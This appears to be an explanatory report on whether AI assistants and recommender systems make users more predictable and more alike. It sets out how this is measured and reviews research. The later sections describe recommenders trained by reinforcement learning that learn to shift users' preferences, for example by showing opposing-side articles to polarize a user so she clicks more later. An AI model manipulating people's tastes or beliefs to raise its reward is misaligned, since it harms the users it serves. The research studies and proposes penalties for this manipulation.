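# Do AI assistants make their users more predictable and more alike over time?

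## What it means to become more predictable or more alike, and how each is measured

In this report, AI assistants are systems that suggest what a person should choose, write or think. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, word suggestions on phone keyboards, and recommender systems, which rank songs, products or posts for each user. Someone who relies on such a system for months or years may become easier to predict, because their choices settle into a pattern. They may also become more like other users, because they all get suggestions from the same system, but this is a separate change that needs its own evidence.

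Neither change is bad in itself. A listener who discovers that she loves jazz becomes more predictable, and most people would call that finding her taste. The worry is that people will lose variety they would have wanted to keep. Variety also matters to groups, which solve problems better when their members differ in language, perspective and reasoning. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on why this is so in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, and argue that a few widely shared chatbots put those differences at risk. A group can lose variety without any single user noticing. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that help from an AI agent improved each person's work and saved effort, while variety across the group declined as more people adopted the same agent. The computer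 scientist Stuart Russell has also warned that a recommender that earns money from clicks may gain by making its users more predictable.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) formally describes how a recommender system works. The software scores every item for a given user at a given time and shows the highest-scoring items, 20 of them in the paper's simulations. The user picks from that list or chooses independently. At intervals, the operator retrains the software on what people picked, including the picks it prompted, which creates a feedback loop.

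Text suggestions act on a smaller scale and far more often. A typical phone keyboard displays three words above the keys and updates them after every tap. A language model, a system trained to continue text, supplies the words it ranks as most likely to come next. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020) that this makes the suggestions the most predictable words. A person captioning a photograph of a baseball game may tap "man" where she would otherwise have typed "hitter".

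Chatbots also use language models, but they supply whole drafts, arguments and lists of ideas. The model builds its answer piece by piece from estimated probabilities. Sourati and colleagues argue that this procedure favours common phrasings and ideas over rare ones, and that later training on human ratings reduces variety further. Some chatbots now also work as agents that book the restaurant or buy the book instead of recommending it, so the suggestion and the choice are no longer separate steps.

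### Three outcomes that can move separately

Predictability is how well somebody who knows a person's history can guess her next choice or word. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of what one person chooses, writes or believes. Homogenization is a rise in the similarity between different people's choices, texts or opinions.

Two hypothetical listeners, Ana and Ben, each pick among jazz, metal, folk and pop with equal probability. The best guess about either one's choice is right 25% of the time, and the entropy of each person's choices, a measure of uncertainty explained below, is 2 bits. A year later, Ana picks jazz 85% of the time and Ben picks metal 85% of the time, with 5% for each remaining genre. The best guess is now right 85% of the time for both, and entropy has dropped to about 0.85 bits. Both have become more predictable and narrower in their choices, but they are less alike than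 before. The chance that they pick the same genre on a given evening has fallen from 25% to 9%.

People can also become less predictable and more alike. Suppose Ana starts out listening mostly to jazz and Ben mostly to metal, and a streaming service then gives them the same mixed playlist until each picks evenly among the four genres. Both now have broader taste and are harder to predict, but they are also more alike. A service's claim to broaden every customer's taste can therefore be true even if its customers are becoming more alike.

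People usually become more predictable as their choices narrow, but not always. A listener who plays the four genres in a fixed rotation has as much variety as four genres allow, yet anyone who knows the rotation can predict her next choice with certainty. If she instead tosses a coin each evening to choose between two of them, jazz and metal, her range halves but she becomes harder to predict.

Something similar appears in data on real choices. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two language-model agents then picked the same number of items for each person, a generic agent with no information about the person and a personalized agent with a 20-line summary of their past ChatGPT conversations. The generic agent's picks were more popular than people's own, making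 them 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive, but they covered a wider range of categories by 0.29 standard deviations. The personalized agent's picks were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, but closer to one another in content by 0.18 standard deviations.

Personalization does not always make choices more distinctive. In a companion study that used the Facebook pages of 1,000 people, Matz and colleagues found that the personalized agent made choices slightly less distinctive, by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. They also measured distinctiveness indirectly, by how unpopular the chosen items are, so two people who pick the same obscure film would both score as distinctive.

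### Measuring choices

Entropy is the usual measure of variety in a list of choices. If pᵢ is the share of choices that go to option i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

After Ana's year of jazz, the jazz term contributes about 0.20 bits to her entropy and each of the other three genres about 0.22, for a total of 0.85 bits. The largest possible value is log₂ k for k options. Matz and colleagues divide by this maximum to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1, which lets them compare people with different numbers of categories. Ana's normalized entropy is 0.42. The result depends on how the researcher defines the categories. A listener who goes from twenty jazz musicians to one has narrowed her listening a great deal, but her entropy over genres doesn't change if she still plays the same proportion of jazz.

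*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures predictability as the hit rate of the best possible guess. Given a person's history h, let π(h) be the probability of her most likely next choice. Her predictability, Π, is the average of π(h) over all her histories. No algorithm can exceed Π, because the best it can do is guess the most likely choice every time. A recommender's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on its users' predictability. That accuracy may rise because users have become more predictable, or only because engineers have improved the software.

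Nobody can observe Π directly, so researchers commonly infer it from entropy. The step uses Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. For C options it sets

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (C − 1)

and solves for Π. With Π = 0.85 and C = 4, the right-hand side comes to 0.85 bits, which is Ana's case. The formula is exact for her because she spreads her remaining choices evenly over the other genres. For anyone else it gives only a ceiling. Consider a listener who picks jazz three times in four, metal the rest of the time, and nothing else. Her entropy is 0.81 bits, lower than Ana's, and the formula puts her ceiling at about 86%. The best guess about her is right only 75% of the time. So a study that ranks people by entropy can put them in the opposite order from a study that ranks them by hit rate.

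A measure of predictability also has to account for the order of choices. Entropy computed from shares alone is 2 bits for the listener with the fixed rotation, the same as for somebody who chooses at random. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023), which applies the method to clicks and purchases, therefore uses a version of entropy that accounts for order. The standard estimator works like a file-compression program. At each point in the record, it finds the shortest run of choices that has not occurred before. If those runs are long, the person often repeats earlier sequences and the entropy is low. The estimate becomes exact only as the record grows without limit, so it is unreliable for short histories.

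Xu and colleagues describe the best-known use of the method, in which Song and colleagues applied it to records of the phone towers that carried people's calls. They found that a person's next location could be predicted correctly at most 93% of the time. Daily routines can produce figures this high without any AI assistant, so high predictability alone is weak evidence of an assistant's influence. Showing influence requires a change in predictability, measured against a suitable comparison.

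The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, measures how unevenly choices fall on items. If a person has consumed d different items, wᵢ is the number of times she has consumed item i, and w̄ is the average of those numbers, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 d² w̄)

Twenty choices spread evenly over four genres give a coefficient of 0. Ana's twenty, 17 for jazz and one for each of the other three genres, give 0.6. Barlacchi and colleagues compute the individual coefficient only over items that the person has consumed. If Ana gives up everything except jazz, her list has only one item and her coefficient falls to 0, as if her taste were perfectly balanced. Counting the three abandoned genres as zeros would give 0.75. Readers of such studies therefore need the number of distinct items alongside the coefficient.

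Researchers also apply the formula to the whole population's purchases or plays, item by item. This collective Gini coefficient measures how far demand concentrates on a few hits. To compare people with one another, Barlacchi and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two people share by the number that either has consumed:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two listeners have ten songs each and share two, they have 18 different songs between them, so their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. The average overlap across all pairs describes the group. This average depends heavily on the size of the catalogue. Barlacchi and colleagues found far more overlap among shoppers in an Amazon dataset with 1,448 items than among listeners in a Last.fm dataset with 9,254 artists, because the Last.fm catalogue is larger and more scattered.

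The table applies these measures to Ana and Ben, with twenty choices each, and adds the case in which both turn to jazz.

| Measure | Both pick evenly | Ana 85% jazz, Ben 85% metal | Both 85% jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each person | 2 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Best guess about each person | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Gini coefficient of each person | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Collective Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
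| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of picking the same genre | 25% | 9% | 73% |

The measures computed on one person do not distinguish the middle column from the last. Jaccard overlap does not change, because each listener has played every genre at least once and the index does not count how often. The collective coefficient rises even when Ana and Ben become less alike, so rising concentration of sales on popular items does not by itself show that customers have become more alike.

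### Measuring texts and opinions

Text has no fixed list of options, so researchers have had to find substitutes. The simplest comes from Arnold and colleagues, who count a word as predictable if the keyboard would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. They apply this rule even to captions that people typed with the suggestions switched off. Because the count describes the text and not how people typed it, captions written with and without suggestions can be compared. The measure is coarse because a word that the model ranks fourth counts the same as a word that nobody would have guessed.

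Perplexity uses the model's full probabilities. For a text of N words (strictly, of tokens, which are words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, equivalent to an entropy of 2 bits per word. A few unlikely words can raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), a language model gave the fragment "distort" in a scientific abstract a probability of about two in a million.

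A perplexity score is always relative to a particular model, and there is no single standard for human writing to compare it with. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that people writing in a second language may keep to familiar constructions and a smaller vocabulary, and careful writers may cut their own oddities, so both can produce low-perplexity text without any AI. Perplexity under a general model also doesn't show whether a writer has become easier to predict from her own earlier work, because the model has no record of that work.

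Texts can become more predictable and more alike even as their vocabulary becomes more varied, so counting different words is not enough to detect either change. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When the models were told simply to improve the story, a standard index of vocabulary variety rose by 53% on average. Yet the rewrites from all three models had lower perplexity than the originals when measured with GPT-2, an older model. The drop was large for GPT-5.4 and small for Gemini. The stories also became more similar in style, and Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 stylistic features.

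Comparing what people say is harder than comparing how they say it. As *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes, essays can converge in their claims, themes, examples or narrative elements as well as in their phrasing. The common tool is an embedding: a model called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should end up with similar lists. When every list xᵢ has been scaled to length 1, the similarity of two texts is the product xᵢ · xⱼ, known as the cosine, and the similarity of a group of n texts is the average over all pairs:

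S = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ xᵢ · xⱼ, for all i ≠ j

The average similarity of a set of essays can be the same whether all of them are moderately alike or only two are very alike. Three essays with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.5, as do three essays in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

A more serious defect, which came to light in 2026, is that similarity measures can change with text length. In August of that year Fengming Liu, a researcher at the University of Chicago, reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew the finding in November. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) explains that the conservative users' comments shrank from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking.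 The similarity measure fell as the comments got shorter and levelled off when their length did, which looked like the start of homogenization.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length distorts embedding similarity. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found a mean similarity of 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150 words. That difference is eight times the effect Liu had originally reported. They then replaced each comment in the original study with a random one of about the same length, which removed all information about topic, author and date. The substitutes still reproduced 81% of the gap between conservatives and progressives. When Liu repeated the analysis with another encoder and compared only comments of similar length, the conservative shift shrank to 0.13 standard deviations,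 with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48.

The level of the similarity score means little either, because it depends on the encoder. Random pairs of these comments score 0.92 under the encoder in Liu's original study and 0.11 under its replacement. Liu and Shu warn about studies that follow texts over time or compare groups whose texts differ in length, especially those that use encoders never trained to compare sentences. An experiment in which both groups write texts of equal length is much safer. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats the diversity of texts as something no single number captures, so it fixes in advance a set of measures that covers meaning, style and shared word sequences. Agreement among several measures is better evidence than any one of them, though they can share a flaw such as sensitivity to length.

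For opinions on a numerical scale, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

σ = √((1/n) Σ (oᵢ − ō)²)

Here oᵢ is one person's opinion and ō is the average. A falling σ means that opinions have moved closer together overall. This can happen even as a group splits into two camps, so a fall in σ does not always mean agreement, although people tend to read it that way. Suppose four people place themselves at 10, 30, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 31.6. If the lower two both move to 20 and the upper two both move to 80, the standard deviation falls to 30, although the group has split into two camps. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) makes this objection in general form and proposes an index that rises when opinions cluster in this way. *Opinion dynamics* (2025)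 separates dispersion (how far opinions spread) from bimodality (how far they gather around two points), and notes that there is no agreed way to rank the cases between full consensus and an even split between the extremes.

The standard deviation also doesn't show the direction in which opinions move. It would stay the same if a chatbot moved every user 20 points to the right, or if two users swapped positions. Studies of persuasion therefore also need the average and each person's movement. The individual movements reveal depolarization, in which people who leaned in opposite directions move towards each other.

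### Assisted output, lasting change and cause

All of these measures apply to something a person has produced or chosen, often with the assistant's help, so a change in the measure may not reflect a change in the person. In the experiment by Matz and colleagues, the agents did the choosing, and van Nuenen's models rewrote stories without the writers taking part. Both studies show that the output changes when a language model produces it, but neither could show that a person had changed. To test that, researchers have to take the assistant away and look at what people choose or write on their own. An effect that remains is called carry-over, and it may be much smaller than the effect on assisted work, or absent.

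With recommenders, the difficulty takes another form because the system controls what people see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models a user's choice as depending on the items on offer and the user's preferences. Suppose a listener likes jazz and metal equally, and the service shows her nine jazz albums for every metal album. In this model, she will pick jazz 90% of the time. Her listening record will look like a jazz lover's, and its entropy will fall from 1 bit to 0.47, although her preferences haven't changed. A preference shift has occurred only if she would choose differently from the same selection of albums.

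A real shift in a user's preferences may not be caused by the system, since people's tastes also change as they grow older, make friends or get bored. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare how a user's preferences actually change with how they would change if she could see and weigh all existing content. Nobody can observe that, so they instead use how her preferences would change with a recommender that shows random items, and call this her natural preference shift. The induced shift is what the real system adds to it. The substitute is imperfect because a random feed is also an environment somebody built, but it provides a comparison that is missing from a record of one user over time.

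In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, whether recommenders seem to narrow individual tastes depends on the comparison used. Over 24 monthly rounds, each simulated user's consumption became more uneven. This also happened in the runs where nobody followed any recommendation, and there the recommender cannot have caused it. Some of the narrowing probably comes from how the simulated users choose on their own, since they drew 40% of the options for their independent choices from their past favourites. At the end of the simulation, users who had followed more recommendations generally had less uneven consumption, clearly so for music and only mildly for shopping. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that this apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory, because every user narrows over time. But the comparison between levels of use is better evidence about cause, and it suggests that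 following recommendations makes individual consumption more diverse.

A study can show that a chatbot caused a change without showing that the change lasts, and vice versa. An experiment that randomly assigns people to write with or without a chatbot can show how the chatbot affects their writing while they use it, but if the experiment ends there, it can't show whether they write differently afterward. A survey that tests the same people unaided every year for three years can detect a lasting change, but it can't establish whether the chatbot or something else caused it.

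## Why a recommender might gain from changing what users want

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on machines that pursue the wrong objective, Stuart Russell warns that social media recommenders may make their users more predictable. Companies typically train these recommenders to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the software shows. Russell argues that changing what a person likes gets more clicks than finding out what she likes and showing her more of it, because a more predictable user can be given items she is likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably. A recommender that learns from clicks would then learn to make its users more extreme, even though nobody at the company had asked for that. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* points out that the argument doesn't require clever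 software.

A recommender could get more clicks from Ana after her choices went from an even mix of four genres to 85% jazz. Suppose a service offers her one album an evening, and she clicks only if it belongs to the genre she wants that evening. Before the change, no recommender could average more than 25 clicks in a hundred evenings. Afterwards, one that always shows jazz would average 85. Ana became more predictable, which raised the limit on clicks, while better software could only have brought the recommender closer to the old limit.

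A recommender gains from users who click reliably, not from predictability alone. A user who ignores every item is easy to predict but brings in no money for a company that sells clicks. The argument therefore applies most directly to systems rewarded for clicks, and less directly to systems rewarded for accurate predictions.

Russell describes this as already happening, and critics have objected that he offers little evidence. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that current ones did. People are hard to change, so any gain from making a user more predictable might be too small to detect amid the noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing her what she already likes. Clicks can also become more predictable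 without any change in what the user wants. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may go on to watch its other videos, but she may have wanted such videos all along.

Another participant in the discussion, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation for extreme content in people's feeds: it gets clicks immediately, so software that maximizes clicks will show it whether or not it changes anyone. Observing the feed can't show which explanation is right. Reallyeli suggested giving a recommender a choice between an item that many users would click and one that fewer would click but would polarize those who did. A recommender that regularly chose the polarizing item would be giving up immediate clicks, which the simpler explanation can't account for.

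Russell co-wrote the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) reviewed the evidence for each link in the loop. They found some evidence that clicks affect what people see, that what people see affects what they think, and that what they think affects what they click. The effects were often small or depended on the context, and studies had measured them too differently for the results to be combined into evidence for a complete loop.

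### Intent, incentive and side effect

People on the forum disagreed partly about whether a recommender could radicalize people "intentionally". SamClarke replied that intent doesn't matter if changing users' preferences is a good way to score well in training. The models below don't require the software to have a concept of the user's mind or a wish to alter it.

A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score, even if it never acts on that incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning method would find the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present for years without consequences before a change in the training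 method reveals it.

Users may also change as a side effect. A recommender that shows jazz because Ana clicks on jazz may deepen her love of it, even if her later clicks played no part in the choice. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) distinguish this from exploitation by comparing the system with a hypothetical one that went through the same training in a world where recommendations cannot affect preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real system exploits its influence on users. Otherwise, any change in users is a side effect. This definition is sound but difficult to apply to a working platform, because nobody can train a recommender on people whose preferences never respond to what they are shown.

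### Why planning ahead creates the incentive

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the software maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the next click counts and the system is short-sighted, or myopic. With γ near 1, a recommendation that loses a click today is worthwhile if it makes enough later clicks more likely. Carroll and colleagues report growing use of these methods, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

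Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to show where the incentive comes from. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's immediate response and then to the reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's later interests, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. The software can't observe her interests directly, because it has only a record of what it showed and what she clicked. But it may still learn by trial and error to change them if doing so raises its later reward.

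Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a simulation with three sources of political articles (left-wing, centrist and right-wing). Each user had a probability of clicking on each source and received 30 recommendations. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation also included a polarization effect, based on studies of social media. An article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on her own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance.

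A rough calculation shows how changing a user's tastes can increase total clicks. If the strong-left user's tastes stayed the same, showing her only left-wing articles would yield 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her click rate on left-wing articles to the ceiling. The system would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing articles that followed, for a total of 17.3. It would lose 2.4 clicks early on and gain 7.7 later. A system that optimized only for immediate clicks would never show her the right-wing articles.

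The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing how a left-wing user responded to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed her mainly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who had not appeared in training. It showed centrist users, whom it could not polarize, articles that suited their initial tastes. This pattern is hard to explain by immediate clicks alone, so it meets reallyeli's challenge within the simulation.

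The gain was modest, however. A simple alternative got a similar number of clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy although a less harmful one was nearly as good. The result also lends some support to zdgroff's suspicion that the benefits of changing people are small. The alternative still polarized users a little as a side effect, because about a third of its ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side.

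### How a short-sighted system can shift users

Krueger and colleagues show that setting γ to 0 can hide the incentive without removing it. In one of their tests, a learner chooses in every round between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners did. Cooperating stands for any action that gives up reward now for more later, such as changing a user.

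Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The reward formula stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often began to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the higher rewards that resulted when the method compared scores, so it copied them. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time with γ at 0. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised the reward, and it attributed the higher reward to the current action.

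They also built a toy news recommender that tried to predict which article a user would click. In this simulation, users always became more interested in the topic of the top article, and types of user who disliked the top articles visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and learning faster, but users' interests and the mix of user types also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The simulation guarantees some change, so the relevant finding is that the training method increased it. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their influence on users.

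The simulation also distinguishes two ways a platform's audience can become easier to predict. Individual users may change, or the unpredictable ones may leave. If Ana cancels her subscription and only devoted jazz fans remain, the service's predictions will improve even though nobody's taste has changed. A study comparing a platform's users in different years could mistake these departures for changes in individual users.

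Users' interests can shift even when the recommender has no incentive to shift them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed how clicks feed back into interest. They proved that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item shown repeatedly will drift without limit. The conditions are roughly that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further.

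Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed five items at a time over 5,000 steps. One version had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most. It did no planning, yet both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to a handful of items. Versions that had to infer interests from clicks drove the user to extremes more slowly. Random recommendations eventually had the same effect, but took the longest. So a more accurate recommender can narrow its users' interests more, even with no incentive to do so. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items and limiting how often each one appears, because the drift depends on endless repetition.

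### What repeated exposure does to a taste

The conclusions of all these models rest on an assumption about how people respond to what they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use one of the simplest. They represent a person's taste as an arrow p and an item as another arrow q, both of length 1. The product p · q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, is the person's affinity for the item. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each exposure, the taste becomes

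p + η (p · q) q

scaled back to length 1. The step size η sets how strongly people respond. They turn towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose a listener's taste lies at 60 degrees to an album that the service keeps recommending, and η is 0.5. If the album points along the horizontal axis, q is (1, 0) and p is (0.50, 0.87), so her affinity is 0.50. The update adds 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 to the first coordinate, which gives (0.75, 0.87), or (0.65, 0.76) after scaling back to length 1. Her taste is now at about 49 degrees and her affinity is about 0.65. Each further exposure divides the tangent of the angle by 1.5. After three exposures in total, her taste is at 27 degrees and her affinity is 0.89. After ten, her taste is within 2 degrees of the album.

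High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a service has found what somebody likes. In this model, a recommender needs only one item that the listener mildly likes, which it can then repeat forever. For this listener, the amounts by which each affinity falls short of the maximum of 1 add up to about 1.3, no matter how long the service runs. This is why Dean and Morgenstern call the usual goal of maximizing ratings almost trivial here.

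Someone who starts at 120 degrees has an affinity of −0.50 for the same album, and one exposure moves her to about 131 degrees. Repeated exposure makes her dislike as firm and predictable as the other listener's liking. Showing everyone the same album would therefore split listeners into those who like it and those who dislike it, with people in each group growing more alike as the two groups move further apart. With personalized recommendations, people would converge only if the service chose similar items for them.

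Dean and Morgenstern take on the harder goal of recommending items people enjoy without changing their tastes. They mix items whose effects on taste cancel out. For example, if two albums lie 60 degrees to either side of a listener's taste, showing each half the time pulls her equally in both directions. The method needs a varied enough catalogue and a good estimate of her original taste. That estimate is hard to get because every recommendation made to learn her taste also changes it.

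Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a recommender that learns while the user changes. They criticize Jiang and colleagues for treating items as unrelated, since real systems use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. In their model, a user is somewhat more likely than the system predicts to click on items with a positive score, and somewhat less likely to click on those with a negative score. For a user of medium sensitivity, the system might predict a 67% chance of a click when the true chance is 83%. The system then raises its estimate, but the user's interest has moved again, so the estimate never catches up.

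Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system stays put only when the user has no preferences, and that any initial preference, however slight, moves it away from that point. The arrow that represents the user's estimated tastes grows longer at every step, so the predicted likes and dislikes keep getting stronger. The researchers call this preference amplification. It does not necessarily benefit the business. In an experiment on a large video service at Facebook, they raised engagement by up to 2% by showing less potentially objectionable content.

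These models leave out boredom. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that researchers should start from effects psychologists have observed. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment they cite, people rated the proportions of fictitious products 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale with each additional viewing. Hedonic adaptation has the opposite effect, as pleasure fades and people return to their usual level of happiness. In another experiment, listeners rated their enjoyment of a song 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. Both experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about months of use.

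Curmei and colleagues model mere exposure as moving a person's taste towards the item by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step. Adaptation similarly moves it back towards the person's baseline. If the fraction is 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, a listener who keeps hearing the same album settles about 91% of the way from her baseline to the album. If the two fractions are equal, she settles halfway. Adaptation thus limits the shift but doesn't prevent it. In the model, the shift also fades once the recommendations stop. At 1% a step, half of it is gone after about 69 steps. Whether an assistant's influence carries over into unaided choices may therefore depend on how strongly people return to a baseline, which we can't learn from any of these simulations.

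Curmei and colleagues also model reactions to surprise. If an item is better than expected, the user's preferences move towards it, but her expectations rise too, and eventually the same item disappoints her. In this model, a recommender that always shows the current favourite produces cycles of enthusiasm and boredom instead of steady narrowing. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so this part of their model is also speculative. But they make a strong objection to Jiang and colleagues' model, which implies that interest in an item can grow without limit, although nobody's interest does. They also object to Kalimeris and colleagues' model, because in it the recommender's estimate of a user directly affects her true preferences, even though she never sees the estimate.

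In one of their simulations, the recommender shows only items that lie in the direction the user's taste has just moved, so her taste keeps circling through the catalogue. Compared with a standard recommender, it produced both higher engagement and higher entropy (more variety) in what she consumed. A recommender can therefore change people's preferences while their choices become more varied, and we would miss that kind of influence if we looked only for falling variety.

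### Predicting a preference shift and penalizing it

These models use rules that researchers wrote by hand to describe how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues propose learning the rules from records of what a service showed people and what they chose, so that a company could estimate a new recommender's effects before releasing it.

Their method infers users' preferences, which nobody can observe, by assuming a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The probability that a user picks item x is proportional to how common x is on the list times exp(β x · u), where u is her current preference and β sets how consistently she follows it. A neural network estimates her next preferences from her history. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the records. To test a new recommender, the researchers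 have it produce a list, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat.

The next step is to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They choose reference points that they consider reasonably safe and count departures from them as suspect. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is her natural shift under random recommendations. They then train a recommender on a penalized objective that gives equal weight to three quantities:

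- the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, which is ordinary engagement
- the value of the same items under her initial preferences
- their value under the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations

A recommender that talks users into liking something new scores well on engagement but loses on the other two counts.

They tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. The table shows results, averaged over 1,000 runs, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

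| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The system that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The planning system raised engagement by moving users' tastes to a narrow region far from where they began. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, reinforcement learning produced much more value by both reference points, though it lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company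 that sells advertising would notice it. The penalized system's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because it adds up the quantities the system was trained to maximize.

The result depends on a feature that Carroll and colleagues built into the simulation to display the incentive. They made users choose less randomly in some regions of taste than in others, with β reaching 1 around one point and 4 around another. If a list contains one item worth 1 to the user and one worth 0, she picks the better item 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. Moving her to the more consistent region therefore raises engagement even if the list stays equally good. This is the mechanism Russell described. The experiment shows that an optimizer will use such regions if they exist, but it cannot show that they exist in real people. Russell's remark about extreme political views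 implies that they do, and testing that would require data on how consistently people with different views choose.

The simulated users also follow an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper never discusses whether the theory applies to recommender systems.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned model instead of the users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training a penalized recommender entirely on simulated choices from the learned model. It still did well with the "real" users, scoring 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences. The model was less reliable at detecting harm. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized reinforcement learner in the table, but it made the unpenalized one look mildly beneficial when it was harmful. It estimated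 that recommender's value at 1.28 by initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08, and at 2.05 by the natural shift when the true figure was −1.09.

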